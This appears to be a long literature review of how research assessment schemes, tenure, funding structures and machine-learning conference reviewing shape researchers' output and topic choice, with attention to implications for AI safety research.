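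Dividing the credit removes an easy way to raise the count. If every author earned a full point, two colleagues could double their totals by putting their names on each other's papers, but with fractional counting they would gain nothing. Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations* that Denmark copied the scheme but stopped dividing at a tenth, so a Danish university that contributed to a paper from 30 institutions received a tenth of the credit instead of a thirtieth.

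Norwegian universities' publication points rose by 82% between 2004 and 2012, and most of the growth came from people who had previously published little or nothing. Aagaard and colleagues report that the number of researchers who published at least once in a given year almost tripled, while research staff grew by only about a fifth. Among those who published, the average number of ordinary publications rose by 20% and that of top-level publications by 10%, but average points fell by 9%, most likely because more authors were sharing each paper. These figures don't quite fit together, because an 82% rise in total points and a 9% fall in the average imply that the number of publishing researchers roughly doubled. Either way, if the scheme had an effect, it was mainly to get inactive researchers to publish.

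It is unclear how much of the growth the scheme caused. Norwegian output in international journals was already rising before the scheme began, and research budgets grew sharply during the same years. Output also kept rising at about the same pace even as the cash value of a point fell considerably. Aagaard and colleagues still think the scheme probably contributed, because publications grew faster than resources. Money may not have been the main motive, since universities used points to set targets for individual staff and to compare colleagues. The scheme's designers had warned that points were unsuitable for judging individuals.

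Norwegian researchers did not move to worse venues on average. Their citation impact stayed about level, and *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) found no sign of a deliberate shift to the least-cited journals. It contrasted this with Australia, where the formula ignored which journal a paper appeared in. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) objects that the 2016 article's own evidence contradicts its conclusion that Norway's model worked better. Even without that objection, comparing two countries a decade apart could not isolate the effect of weighting journals, because the countries also differed in budgets, starting points and how universities passed the incentives on.

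Under the fractional rule, professors in the humanities, where many people write alone, earned about two and a half times as many points on average as professors of medicine, who work in large teams. Aagaard and colleagues thought dividing credit among co-authors was the main reason, although they found no sign that it had discouraged collaboration. Norway stopped using publication points to fund its universities in 2025, as Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024) announced. According to the Research on Research Institute, the system still uses them for hospitals and independent research institutes.

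### Bonuses for individuals in Spain and China

Australia, Britain and Norway paid institutions, but Spain has paid researchers themselves since 1989, through salary bonuses mainly for articles in the top third or so of indexed journals in their subject. Butler cites work showing that Spanish output in indexed journals then rose well above its long-term trend. The Spanish government wanted its scientists to publish more and to publish internationally, so the policy succeeded by the government's own standard. As in Australia, though, researchers could raise this output by sending a paper in English to an indexed journal when they would once have published it in Spanish in a local one.

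From the 1990s until the government restricted the practice in 2020, many Chinese universities paid their staff cash for papers in internationally indexed journals, often with far larger sums for the most prestigious ones. By the reasoning in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, these bonuses should have a stronger effect than a university funding formula because they go directly to the author. Paying much more for prestigious journals should also encourage researchers to aim for them rather than for the easy venues that Australian universities favoured.

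The effect on individual productivity is hard to measure. Databases often mix up Chinese authors because many share the same name in Latin letters. Leibel left China out of a large study of publication records for this reason, but named it as an important case for future research because of its high output, intense pressure to publish and large teams.

### Why salami-slicing is hard to see

Besides doing more research or finding easier journals, researchers can lengthen their publication lists by salami-slicing, which means splitting the results they already have across several papers. This is difficult to identify from outside because readers see only the separate papers, not the full set of results. Two papers from one dataset may answer separate questions that would have made a muddled single article. A group may also publish a result early so that others can use it, then report the next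 stage a year later. Software that looks for repeated text will catch a researcher who publishes the same findings twice, but not one who carefully divides different findings between two papers.

Many people treat long publication lists as indirect evidence of salami-slicing, which means splitting one piece of work into several papers. Leibel discusses a study that has been used this way, by Brischoux and Angelier (2015), of evolutionary biologists at France's National Centre for Scientific Research. Newly employed junior researchers there had published almost twice as many articles as those hired about a decade earlier. But the study compared people who had won permanent posts, so tougher selection by committees that favour long lists could explain the rise. Researchers can also lengthen their lists by co-authoring more papers.

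More direct evidence is scarce and does not point to widespread splitting. Aagaard and colleagues looked for "salami publishing" in the Norwegian data and found no evidence of it, though national totals could hide many individual cases. Leibel also cites an analysis of life sciences papers, which found that articles from 2013 contained more figures and much more supplementary material than articles from the early 1990s, the opposite of what we would expect if papers were getting thinner. Researchers could still be splitting work that would fit in one paper, even if each paper is longer than earlier ones were.

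### Longer lists without more output

Leibel's study takes up the question of sharing directly. It starts from an identity:

average papers per CV = (P × k) / N

The average CV lists P × k / N papers, where P is the number of distinct papers, k is the average number of authors on each and N is the number of researchers. If six researchers each write one paper alone, the average CV lists 6 × 1 / 6 = 1 paper. If they work in groups of three and still write six papers in total, the average CV lists 6 × 3 / 6 = 3 papers, although they have produced no more than before. With fractional counting, each author gets a third of the credit for each paper, so the average is still one.

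To find out which of these quantities had changed, Leibel reconstructed the publication records of researchers in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The largest sample contained over 200,000 people, and the main analysis used the 90,735 whose records matched most closely across two databases. All had published for at least ten years, and Leibel compared their output over the first ten. Leibel excluded researchers with more than 20 co-authors on average.

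Authors seldom contribute equally, so Leibel did not divide credit equally. In the measure used, the first of n authors receives a share of

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

On a paper with three authors, the first gets 61% of the credit, the middle one 11% and the last 28%. The last author gets more than the middle one because earlier research had found that last authors usually contribute more in the fields Leibel studied. On a paper with six authors, the first author's share drops to 41%.

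The results compare people who began publishing in 1996–1999 with those who began in 2011–2014:

| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Earth and environmental sciences | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

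Publication lists grew in every field, by one or two papers per researcher, but the number of authors per paper grew faster. After Leibel divided the credit among each paper's authors, only the rise in chemistry and the fall in the life sciences were statistically significant. Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, varying the database, the division of credit among middle authors, the strictness of the matching and the definition of an active researcher. The increase in chemistry disappeared, but the decline in the life sciences remained. A larger sample that included people who had published for only five years showed even clearer signs of decline.

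An earlier study of researchers who started publishing between 1900 and 1998 also found no rise in output after dividing credit among coauthors. Researchers in leading American sociology departments, however, did publish more, even after an adjustment for collaboration. Leibel also found increases in Italy and Spain. Both countries had reformed research assessment, and their scientists had moved towards international journals, so the databases may have recorded a change of venue as an increase in output. Leibel found no increase in any field in Britain, the United States, France or Germany, where researchers have long published mainly in English-language journals.

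The British result is consistent with Banal-Estañol and colleagues, who did not find higher output per author, although the two studies cover different disciplines. Neither study shows that assessment has no effect. Leibel describes trends and does not compare researchers under strong and weak pressure, so output might have fallen further without the pressure. Pressure could also be one reason for the larger teams. When committees count every co-authored paper in full, researchers can lengthen their CVs with less work by joining a colleague's project than by starting their own, and this needn't involve any bad practice.

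Flat output does not rule out salami-slicing either. If the experiments became harder, the six researchers in groups of three might complete only three sets of results in the time that used to yield six. By publishing each set as two papers, they would still produce six papers, or one each after dividing credit. Leibel acknowledges that slicing may have become more common, and argues only that longer publication lists are not evidence of it, because collaboration is enough to explain them.

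Leibel's measure is also a poor guide to workload. If a paper takes more effort now than it did in 1996, researchers who publish at the same rate as their predecessors may be working harder. Some listed authors contribute almost nothing, and some contributors are not listed. These practices would distort the trend only if they had become more or less common, and Leibel knew of no evidence that they had.

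### Computer science is mostly missing

Hardly any of this evidence concerns computer science, the field in which most technical AI safety researchers publish. Butler's breakdown of Australian output lists engineering and mathematics but not computing. Banal-Estañol and colleagues studied economics and business. Leibel included conference papers, which matter in engineering, but computer science was not among the five fields studied. Groen-Xu and colleagues examined British research in general, and Norway's scheme applied to every discipline, but the main findings from both countries are not specific to computing.

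Part of the reason is practical. Schneider left conference papers out of his analysis of citations to Danish research in science and technology because the citation indexes for them were so poor. Studies that rely on indexed journals will miss much of what computer scientists produce, including the papers that matter most for their careers. They also cannot detect a move from demanding conferences to easier ones, which would be machine learning's equivalent of Australia's drift towards less-cited journals.

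Groen-Xu thought British deadlines would have less effect in a field like this one. She said that in "a fast-paced field such as computer science", a five-year cycle might not matter so much for which projects people pursue or where they publish, but could be very disruptive for projects that take longer than five years. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles 'force academics to rush out poorer quality research'* supports her reasoning, reporting that an earlier version of the study found stronger effects in disciplines that publish slowly, such as history, than in faster ones.

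A machine-learning group that finishes a paper every few months can fit many projects into a five-year national assessment cycle, including some that fail. But researchers also face much shorter deadlines. A doctoral student may have only a year left before applying for jobs, which is too little time to finish an 18-month safety project, and some AI safety grants last only six months. Groen-Xu warned that people with too little time may stick to "low-hanging fruit", meaning established lines of research and easier journals.

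## Does assessment change which questions researchers choose?

A researcher who sticks to established lines of work may publish as much as one who doesn't, so publication counts are a poor measure of what people choose to study. Studies of topic choice usually measure novelty (how far a paper departs from earlier work) or risk (how likely a project is to produce nothing, or how widely its results vary). Neither is the same as decision relevance. For example, running an existing dangerous-capability evaluation on a new model is neither novel nor very risky, but the result could delay a release. Assessment could therefore make scientists more cautious without making their work less useful.

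### Before and after tenure

American professors face intense pressure to publish until they get tenure, and much less afterwards. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. They compared each person's work in the five years before tenure with the five years after.

On average, professors published more each year until the year before tenure, then levelled off. The turning point moved with the date of tenure, whether tenure came 6 or 14 years after the doctorate, so age alone cannot explain it. Tripodi and colleagues did not find the same break among people from similar doctoral programmes who had not received tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined US government agencies.

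Research output held steady after tenure in ten disciplines, including computer science. It fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where researchers rely less on large laboratory groups. Individual researchers vary a lot around these averages. According to Newswise, an earlier study led by computer scientist Samuel Way found that only about a fifth of researchers followed the familiar path of an early peak and a long decline.

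Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of journals in each paper's references. A paper citing a cell biology journal and an economics journal would probably count as more novel than one citing two cell biology journals. When they compared papers by the same person and allowed for differences between subfields, a paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure. When they allowed for differences between journals instead, the increase was 0.7 points, so more than half of the increase may reflect a change in where professors published. These two estimates do not adjust for the calendar year, but novelty also rose when the researchers ranked papers only against others from the same year and subfield.

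The change was small and gradual, with no obvious break at tenure like the one in output. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) therefore overstates the result in saying that professors "almost always" published their most novel article after tenure. The study itself found only a tendency. The estimates also pool all 15 disciplines, and the main measure of novelty covers only journals, which makes it a poor fit for computer science, where much of the literature is conference papers.

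Changes of topic were more common. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Almost everyone kept at least one earlier topic. In every discipline, professors published fewer papers on their old topics after tenure. In the disciplines where total output held steady, papers on new topics made up the difference.

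After tenure, a smaller share of professors' papers reached the most-cited 5% for their subfield and year. Riskier work could explain this, but there are other possible reasons. Committees give tenure to people whose recent work has gone well, and some of that success is luck, so their later work would look more ordinary even if they changed nothing. The sample also leaves out people who took risks before tenure, failed, and lost their jobs.

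Novel papers can also take longer to gain recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured the novelty of research articles from 2001 across all disciplines by whether they cited combinations of journals that had never appeared together before. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors. A committee that relies on recent citations or journal prestige will therefore tend to undervalue them. The same delay could have lowered the citation results after tenure, because comparing papers of the same age does not correct for some papers gaining citations slowly at first.

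Tripodi and colleagues describe their findings on novelty as correlational. The timing of the break in output is good evidence that the tenure system affects how much researchers publish, but there is weaker evidence that it affects how novel their work is. The study did not measure whether anyone outside research used the results.

### Funding people for longer

A tenured scientist who runs a laboratory still has to keep winning grants. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support three projects. Reviewers liked two but advised Capecchi to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He recalled that the funding would have stopped if strong data had not arrived before the grant ended. Scientists whose risky projects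 fail seldom get to tell such stories, so one success is weak evidence about whether taking such risks is wise.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding biomedical scientists. The standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction. At renewal, reviewers consider only five of a scientist's papers. A scientist who loses the appointment still gets two years of reduced support.

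The first review is also fairly lenient. About 15% of the investigators in the study lost their appointments at that point, compared with 28% of those who reached the second review. A stronger publication record improved a scientist's chance of renewal only at the second review.

HHMI chooses scientists who are already very successful, so comparing them with typical NIH grant holders would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in similar fields. The prizes could not fund a laboratory for long, so the winners still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. The HHMI investigators still had stronger publication records at the time of appointment, averaging 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

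To deal with this, the researchers first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from past publications, funding, field and personal characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between people, such as talent. These are their preferred estimates, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors:

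| Outcome | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | +13% to +73% |
| Papers in the most-cited 25% | +31% | +5% to +63% |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | +55% | +13% to +113% |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | +97% | +23% to +215% |

The effects are large but imprecisely estimated, and they took time to appear. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, so a funder that judged them at that point would have seen no benefit. HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

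Azoulay and colleagues also counted failures, because a jury's skill at picking promising scientists would explain extra successes more easily than extra failures. They defined a "flop" as a paper that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI investigators had roughly a third more flops than the prize winners. But on comparable estimates they also published about a quarter more papers in total, so much of the increase in flops could come from writing more papers rather than from taking bigger risks with each one.

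The subject keywords that librarians attach to biomedical papers provide more direct evidence. Among HHMI investigators, 8.5% of the keywords on later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, and the difference persisted after weighting. The HHMI investigators' keywords had also entered the literature more recently, but only by about seven months, or about 3% of the average keyword age of 23 years. The investigators seem to have moved further from their own past work without moving much closer to the newest topics in science.

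The comparison does not fully rule out the possibility that HHMI's jury picked people who were about to branch out anyway. It also does not isolate the effect of longer funding, since HHMI investigators had generous budgets and detailed feedback from leading scientists too. Per dollar, they did not publish more than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the incentives are the most likely explanation, but they measured the effect of the whole package on an elite group. They do not claim that it would work as well for most scientists, or that HHMI could expand it cheaply.

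### Why safe questions remain popular

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied what scientists gain from taking risks. They mapped existing knowledge using the chemicals listed in the records of about 6.5 million biomedical papers, linking two chemicals if they appeared in the same record. Of the links in papers published from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated known links, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical.

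The more adventurous papers received more citations on average. Whether they were a better bet depends on how often such projects fail. A project's expected citations are its chance of publication multiplied by the average citations for papers of its kind. Suppose 80% of projects that only repeat known links lead to a paper. The other kinds would then need these success rates to earn as many citations on average:

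| What the paper does | Average citations | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeats known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| Makes a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues judged that adventurous projects probably do not succeed often enough for their extra citations to make up for the extra risk. They could not measure the success rate, because their data contain only projects that led to a paper. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had made new links and introduced new chemicals more often than the typical scientist, so the hope of exceptional recognition may explain why some people take the risk. It is harder to take for a researcher who needs three papers in three years, as in the earlier worked example.

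The study also addresses whether biomedicine has narrowed. In 1983 there were 22 unexplored pairs of chemicals for every known link, and by 2008 there were 188. Yet the mix of repeated and new links barely changed, which Foster and colleagues interpret as a growing preference for familiar ground. This is a demanding standard for judging whether a field has narrowed, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, while the number of experiments scientists can run does not. Most pairs also may not be worth testing.

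Foster and colleagues did not compare scientists under strong and weak assessment, so they show that caution could be a sensible response to the rewards but not that the rewards caused it. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* quotes Evans proposing that funders support people independently of their projects, as HHMI does. But more novelty would not necessarily serve decision-makers better. A regulator may need a second study of a known drug's side effects more than the first report of a new compound, even though the second study only repeats a known link.

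### Journal rankings and British economics

Assessment could also narrow a field by favouring certain journals. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2012) compared British research units in innovation studies, which draws on several disciplines, with leading business and management schools. The innovation units did more interdisciplinary work. But the top journals in the Association of Business Schools' ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower-ranked ones, so the business schools looked better when judged by the ranking. An analysis of citations cast doubt on that result. This is evidence that judging research by journal rankings could put interdisciplinary researchers at a disadvantage, but it does not show how many of them changed what they studied.

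Lee, Pham and Gu (2013), in *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, argued that successive national assessments had rewarded British economics departments for publishing in a group of mainstream journals. Departments hired accordingly, and heterodox economics, which includes Marxian and post-Keynesian work, disappeared from most of them.

The comparison of British and American universities by Banal-Estañol and colleagues might seem to contradict this. Economics kept its share of British output in economics and business, although some critics had feared that the 2014 assessment would push researchers from economics towards business topics. The share of papers in top journals rose in both fields.

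The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of narrowing. If a department replaced a Marxian economist with a mainstream one, economics would keep its share of publications even though the range of ideas had shrunk. The findings also cover different periods. Banal-Estañol and colleagues measured only the effect of strengthening an existing system, so their baseline would already include any narrowing caused by earlier assessments. If American departments were also becoming more mainstream, comparing against them would hide some of the change.

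Although the total was stable, there are signs that universities behaved strategically. They could choose which panel would judge their economists, and the number submitting work to the economics panel fell from 60 in 1992 to 28 in 2014. Many of the others submitted to the business panel instead. At universities that switched between the 2008 and 2014 assessments, the share of economics papers in top journals fell relative to their American comparison group, while the share of business papers in top journals did not rise. Banal-Estañol and colleagues suggest that these universities may have given economics lower priority. The universities may also have switched because their economics was already weakening.

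Lee, Pham and Gu document a change in British economics, but without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of it the assessments caused. American economics also has a dominant mainstream, though the United States has never had a national assessment of this kind. The assessments could still have sped up the change by giving departments a financial reason to prefer certain journals.

### When fieldwork does not lead to a paper

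Evidence about AI researchers comes mostly from their own accounts. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 people between March and August 2025. Most were academics in the Global North who develop AI for communities with few resources, often with charities, hospitals or public agencies. These projects are meant to change what the partner does, and that aim is closer to decision relevance than novelty is.

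Several participants said that academic incentives worked against such projects. One said that a doctoral student's peers might publish three papers a year while the student spent months on engineering to get a system into use, with no clear route to a paper. Another said that the emphasis in computer science on publishing many papers was bad for the depth of research. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that researchers often set fieldwork aside in favour of "easily publishable" projects.

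Incentives also affected the content of papers. One participant recalled that early in their career they had to "smuggle" fieldwork into a paper about methods, because no venue would take it on its own. As a result, they put a lot of effort into technical improvements that were not very useful. One of the study's authors admitted to adding trivial theorems to satisfy traditional reviewers. A statistical study of topics would probably miss this, since it would classify such papers as ordinary methods research.

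Interviews are a good way to learn how researchers understand their incentives and what they remember doing in response, but they cannot establish how common those responses are or what the same people would have done under different rules. Participants may also find it easier to blame the system than their own preferences.

The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty. Majumdar and colleagues began with people who had published at venues for social-impact research, then added their co-authors. This leaves out anyone the incentives drove away before they published, which could make the problem look smaller. But people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Majumdar and colleagues also work in the field, drew on their own experience of five projects and openly favour research that leads to practical use.

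Their participants described many obstacles unrelated to publication. Partners lacked money or suitable data, or lost the staff who knew how to use the system. In one wildlife project, a senior official was enthusiastic about AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. Rewarding researchers more for fieldwork would not have made that project useful to the rangers.

AI safety researchers may face a similar choice between engineering and publishing. Someone who spends six months adapting a monitoring tool to a company's systems may end up with a working safeguard but no paper. However, social-impact researchers often work with poorly funded charities, whereas the company could pay for the engineering itself, so the interviews are at best weak evidence about AI safety.

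Participants also said conditions had improved. Several large AI conferences, including AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS, now have special tracks for social-impact work, and their expectations increasingly reflect the trade-off between technical novelty and practical use.

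## What do machine-learning conferences reward in safety papers?

Technical AI safety papers usually have no special track at leading machine-learning conferences. Researchers who want the credit of publishing there submit to the main programme, where their papers compete with those on every other topic in machine learning. Reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck, which affects how many papers researchers have an incentive to submit, and on shared tastes, which affect what kind of paper they have an incentive to write.

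### How a paper gets in

The NeurIPS (2026) *Main Track Handbook* limits a paper's main text to nine pages and requires authors to hide their names. Authors choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers judge the paper as that type. The handbook warns of a high bar for two types, negative results and high-risk ideas with only preliminary evidence. A safety researcher who finds that a promising safeguard doesn't work has a negative result, which faces this high bar even though it may be exactly what a developer needs to know.

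About three reviewers read and score each paper. The authors respond to the criticisms, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, who oversees about a dozen papers, recommends a decision. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and a senior area chair in hard cases. A paper could therefore be accepted over its reviewers' objections, or rejected despite high scores if the area chair found a serious flaw.

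NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions (24.5%), about the same rate as in earlier years. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts the number of submissions for 2026 at 30,709. That figure comes from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, rather than from NeurIPS, but the 2025 figure from RIKEN's AI centre matched the official count (RIKEN AIP, 2025). ICML, another leading conference, accepted 26.6% of its 23,918 submissions in 2026 (RIKEN AIP, 2026).

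Conferences have found enough reviewers to keep up with submissions, but not always enough experienced ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that from 2024 to 2025, the number of NeurIPS reviewers grew by 50% and submissions by 38%. The number of area chairs grew by only 19%, and the programme chairs say that more area chairs than before were new to the job. The programme chairs also say that even experienced reviewers can struggle with new topics whose expert communities are still forming, which describes much of AI safety.

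Researchers also disagree about whether conferences reject good papers for lack of space. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that conferences may be rejecting many borderline papers purely because of limited capacity. The NeurIPS chairs deny that this happened to any important extent in the 2025 main track, where they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold.

### When two committees judge the same papers

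In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Both times, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. In 2021, each committee chose between 25 and 29 papers for special presentation, and only three were on both lists.

Suppose two committees each accept 50 of the same 200 papers, and 25 papers are on both lists. The committees also agree on 125 rejections, and they disagree about the other 50 papers. If they chose at random, they would agree on only 12 or 13 acceptances on average, so review is much better than chance. Still, a paper accepted by one committee has only an even chance of being accepted by the other.

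Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up on the 2014 papers. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later received more citations. Among accepted papers, scores did not correlate with later citations. They concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, and that the field should put less weight on top conference papers when judging researchers.

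The problem has probably grown since. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) studied first-round scores at ICLR, a third leading conference, which publishes its ratings. ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 meeting and 40,458 for 2027. In simulations fitted to each year's scores, the chance that the conference would reject a paper from the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

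Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline, because disagreement among reviewers of the same paper did not increase between 2023 and 2025. Instead, fewer papers stood out. The share of ratings that meant a clear acceptance fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal scores on either side of the threshold. The steepest decline came in 2027, when ICLR had about three reviews per paper instead of nearly four and cut its rating scale from six levels to four. In the simulation, those two changes account for most of that year's drop. These findings cover only scores given before authors replied, and replies can correct a reviewer's mistake.

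Both papers define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common, because nobody can observe true quality. If every reviewer preferred papers with a large table of results, the simulations would count a large table as quality. The simulations can therefore measure how much acceptance depends on luck, but not whether reviewers share a preference for the wrong things.

### Why luck favours submitting more

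The NeurIPS model gives a paper's chance of acceptance according to where it would rank among all submissions. The figure for papers in the second quarter follows from the others and the overall acceptance rate:

| Paper's rank among submissions | Chance of acceptance in the model | Chance if review were perfectly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% | 100% |
| 3–10% | 74% | 100% |
| 10–25% | 51% | Almost 100% |
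| 25–50% | About 25% | 0% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 0% |

If review were consistent, improving a paper enough to move it from the second quarter into the 10–25% band would raise its chance of acceptance by almost 100 percentage points. Under noisy review, the same improvement raises it by about 25 points. Writing another second-quarter paper adds just as much to the author's expected number of acceptances. An author who needs a longer publication list, and could do either in the same time, therefore has no reason to improve the first paper instead of writing a second.

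Noise in reviewing also makes submitting many papers safer than submitting a few. Under consistent review, three papers from the second-best quarter of submissions would all be rejected, but in the model there is a 58% chance that at least one is accepted. Weak papers still rarely succeed, since an author would need to submit about 20 from the bottom half to expect one acceptance. The system therefore rewards producing many passable papers rather than many poor ones.

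Authors can also send a rejected paper to the next conference. If each attempt were independent, a paper with a 25% chance of acceptance would have a 58% chance of getting in within three tries, and one with a 51% chance would have an 88% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because the next committee may notice the same weakness, but revision can raise the odds. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community and finds that resubmission puts more pressure on reviewers than growth in the number of researchers does. In the tenth year, annual submissions reached 193 in the baseline, 364 with growth alone, 489 with resubmission alone, and 867 with both.

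Another submission mostly takes up other people's time. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours, so the three reviews for each submission take six hours of expert time. At that rate, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours. Some conferences have responded by limiting how many papers each author may submit.

### AI-written submissions

AI has made papers easier to write, and NeurIPS has measured part of the effect. In 2026, the chairs of its position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, allowed authors to use AI on the text only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. They checked compliance with AI-detection software from Pangram. NeurIPS (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that the software gave 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) an AI-text score of 100%.

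The software divides a paper into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows with a probability above 0.75, so a person could have written several sentences in every window of a paper that scores 100%.

When the chairs repeated the test with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 100% fell to about 2%. Part of the fall comes from a less sensitive test, because none of ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test scored 100% at that setting. Other comparisons suggest that the original result was not mainly false alarms. At the default setting, 8.2% of position papers from 2025 scored 100%, compared with none of the 159 papers tested from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability held before ChatGPT's release.

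The chairs rejected 178 submissions without review and, for another 123, asked for proof that people had done the substantial writing. One of their warning signs was a person submitting several papers as sole author, as someone might do when using AI to lengthen a publication list. But the detector measures only wording, so its scores don't show who had the ideas, whether the ideas were good, or whether the paper would have been submitted without AI. Position papers are also unusually easy to write with AI because they need no experiments. In the evaluations and datasets track, only 2.1% of a sample of 2026 submissions scored 100% on the detector.

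### A game between authors and reviewers

More submissions could make reviewers hurry, and hurried reviewers could encourage authors to write papers that merely look good. In the game model that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, these two responses can lock each other in. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work, which costs twice as much to produce. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on surface signs of merit. In the main example, an acceptance is worth 1, and an author's average payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work:

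| Author's choice | All reviewers check carefully | All reviewers rely on surface signs |
|---|---|---|
| Work designed for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

If a share y of reviews rely on surface signs, the first strategy, acceptance-oriented work, yields 0.35 + 0.2y and the second yields 0.45 − 0.2y. The two are equal when y is 0.25, so authors start to switch to acceptance-oriented work while three-quarters of reviews are still careful.

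Reviewers face a similar threshold. Work designed for acceptance adds to their load, so shortcuts save them more time as such work becomes more common. If x is the share of authors doing this work, a reviewer's gain from taking shortcuts is −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive when x exceeds one half. In the model, people gradually copy whichever choice benefits them more, and the community ends up either with exploratory authors and careful reviewers or with authors who write for acceptance and reviewers who take shortcuts. Of 1,681 evenly spaced starting points, 532 led to exploratory work and careful reviewing.

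The conference accepts 65% of submissions in both outcomes, so a count of papers would show no difference. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, which makes the second outcome 40% worse. If they had set the second value at 1.2, the second outcome would be better, even though everyone in the model would behave the same way. The model explains how a community could get stuck, but whether that is bad depends on the value they chose.

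If authors can write acceptance-oriented papers quickly enough, the good outcome can break down even when reviewers stay careful. An author who can write two such papers in the time one exploratory paper takes gets a payoff of 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 from careful reviewers, compared with 0.45 for exploring. AI writing tools could have this effect, although they could also speed up exploratory work. Once the bad outcome is established, small reforms fail. In the example, an institution would have to fund careful checks on more than 75% of submissions, or pay reviewers more than the 0.2 they gain from shortcuts.

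Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to any conference. Evidence that reviewers behave this way is patchy. The NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. The steady disagreement among ICLR's reviewers neither confirms nor refutes the model, because reviewers who all rely on the same surface signs could agree closely.

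The model also leaves those surface signs unspecified. In safety research, critics have pointed to comparable scores, benchmark gains and striking failures.

### Comparable scores and tiny changes to images

In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that an almost invisible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers soon turned this discovery into a standard problem. The attacker tries to make a model misclassify an image without changing any pixel's colour values by more than a fixed amount, commonly 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A defence's score, its robust accuracy, is the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

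Defending image classifiers against adversarial attacks is an attractive problem for authors and reviewers because the images are free to download, the rules fit in one line, and a table can compare a new defence with existing ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks defences this way.

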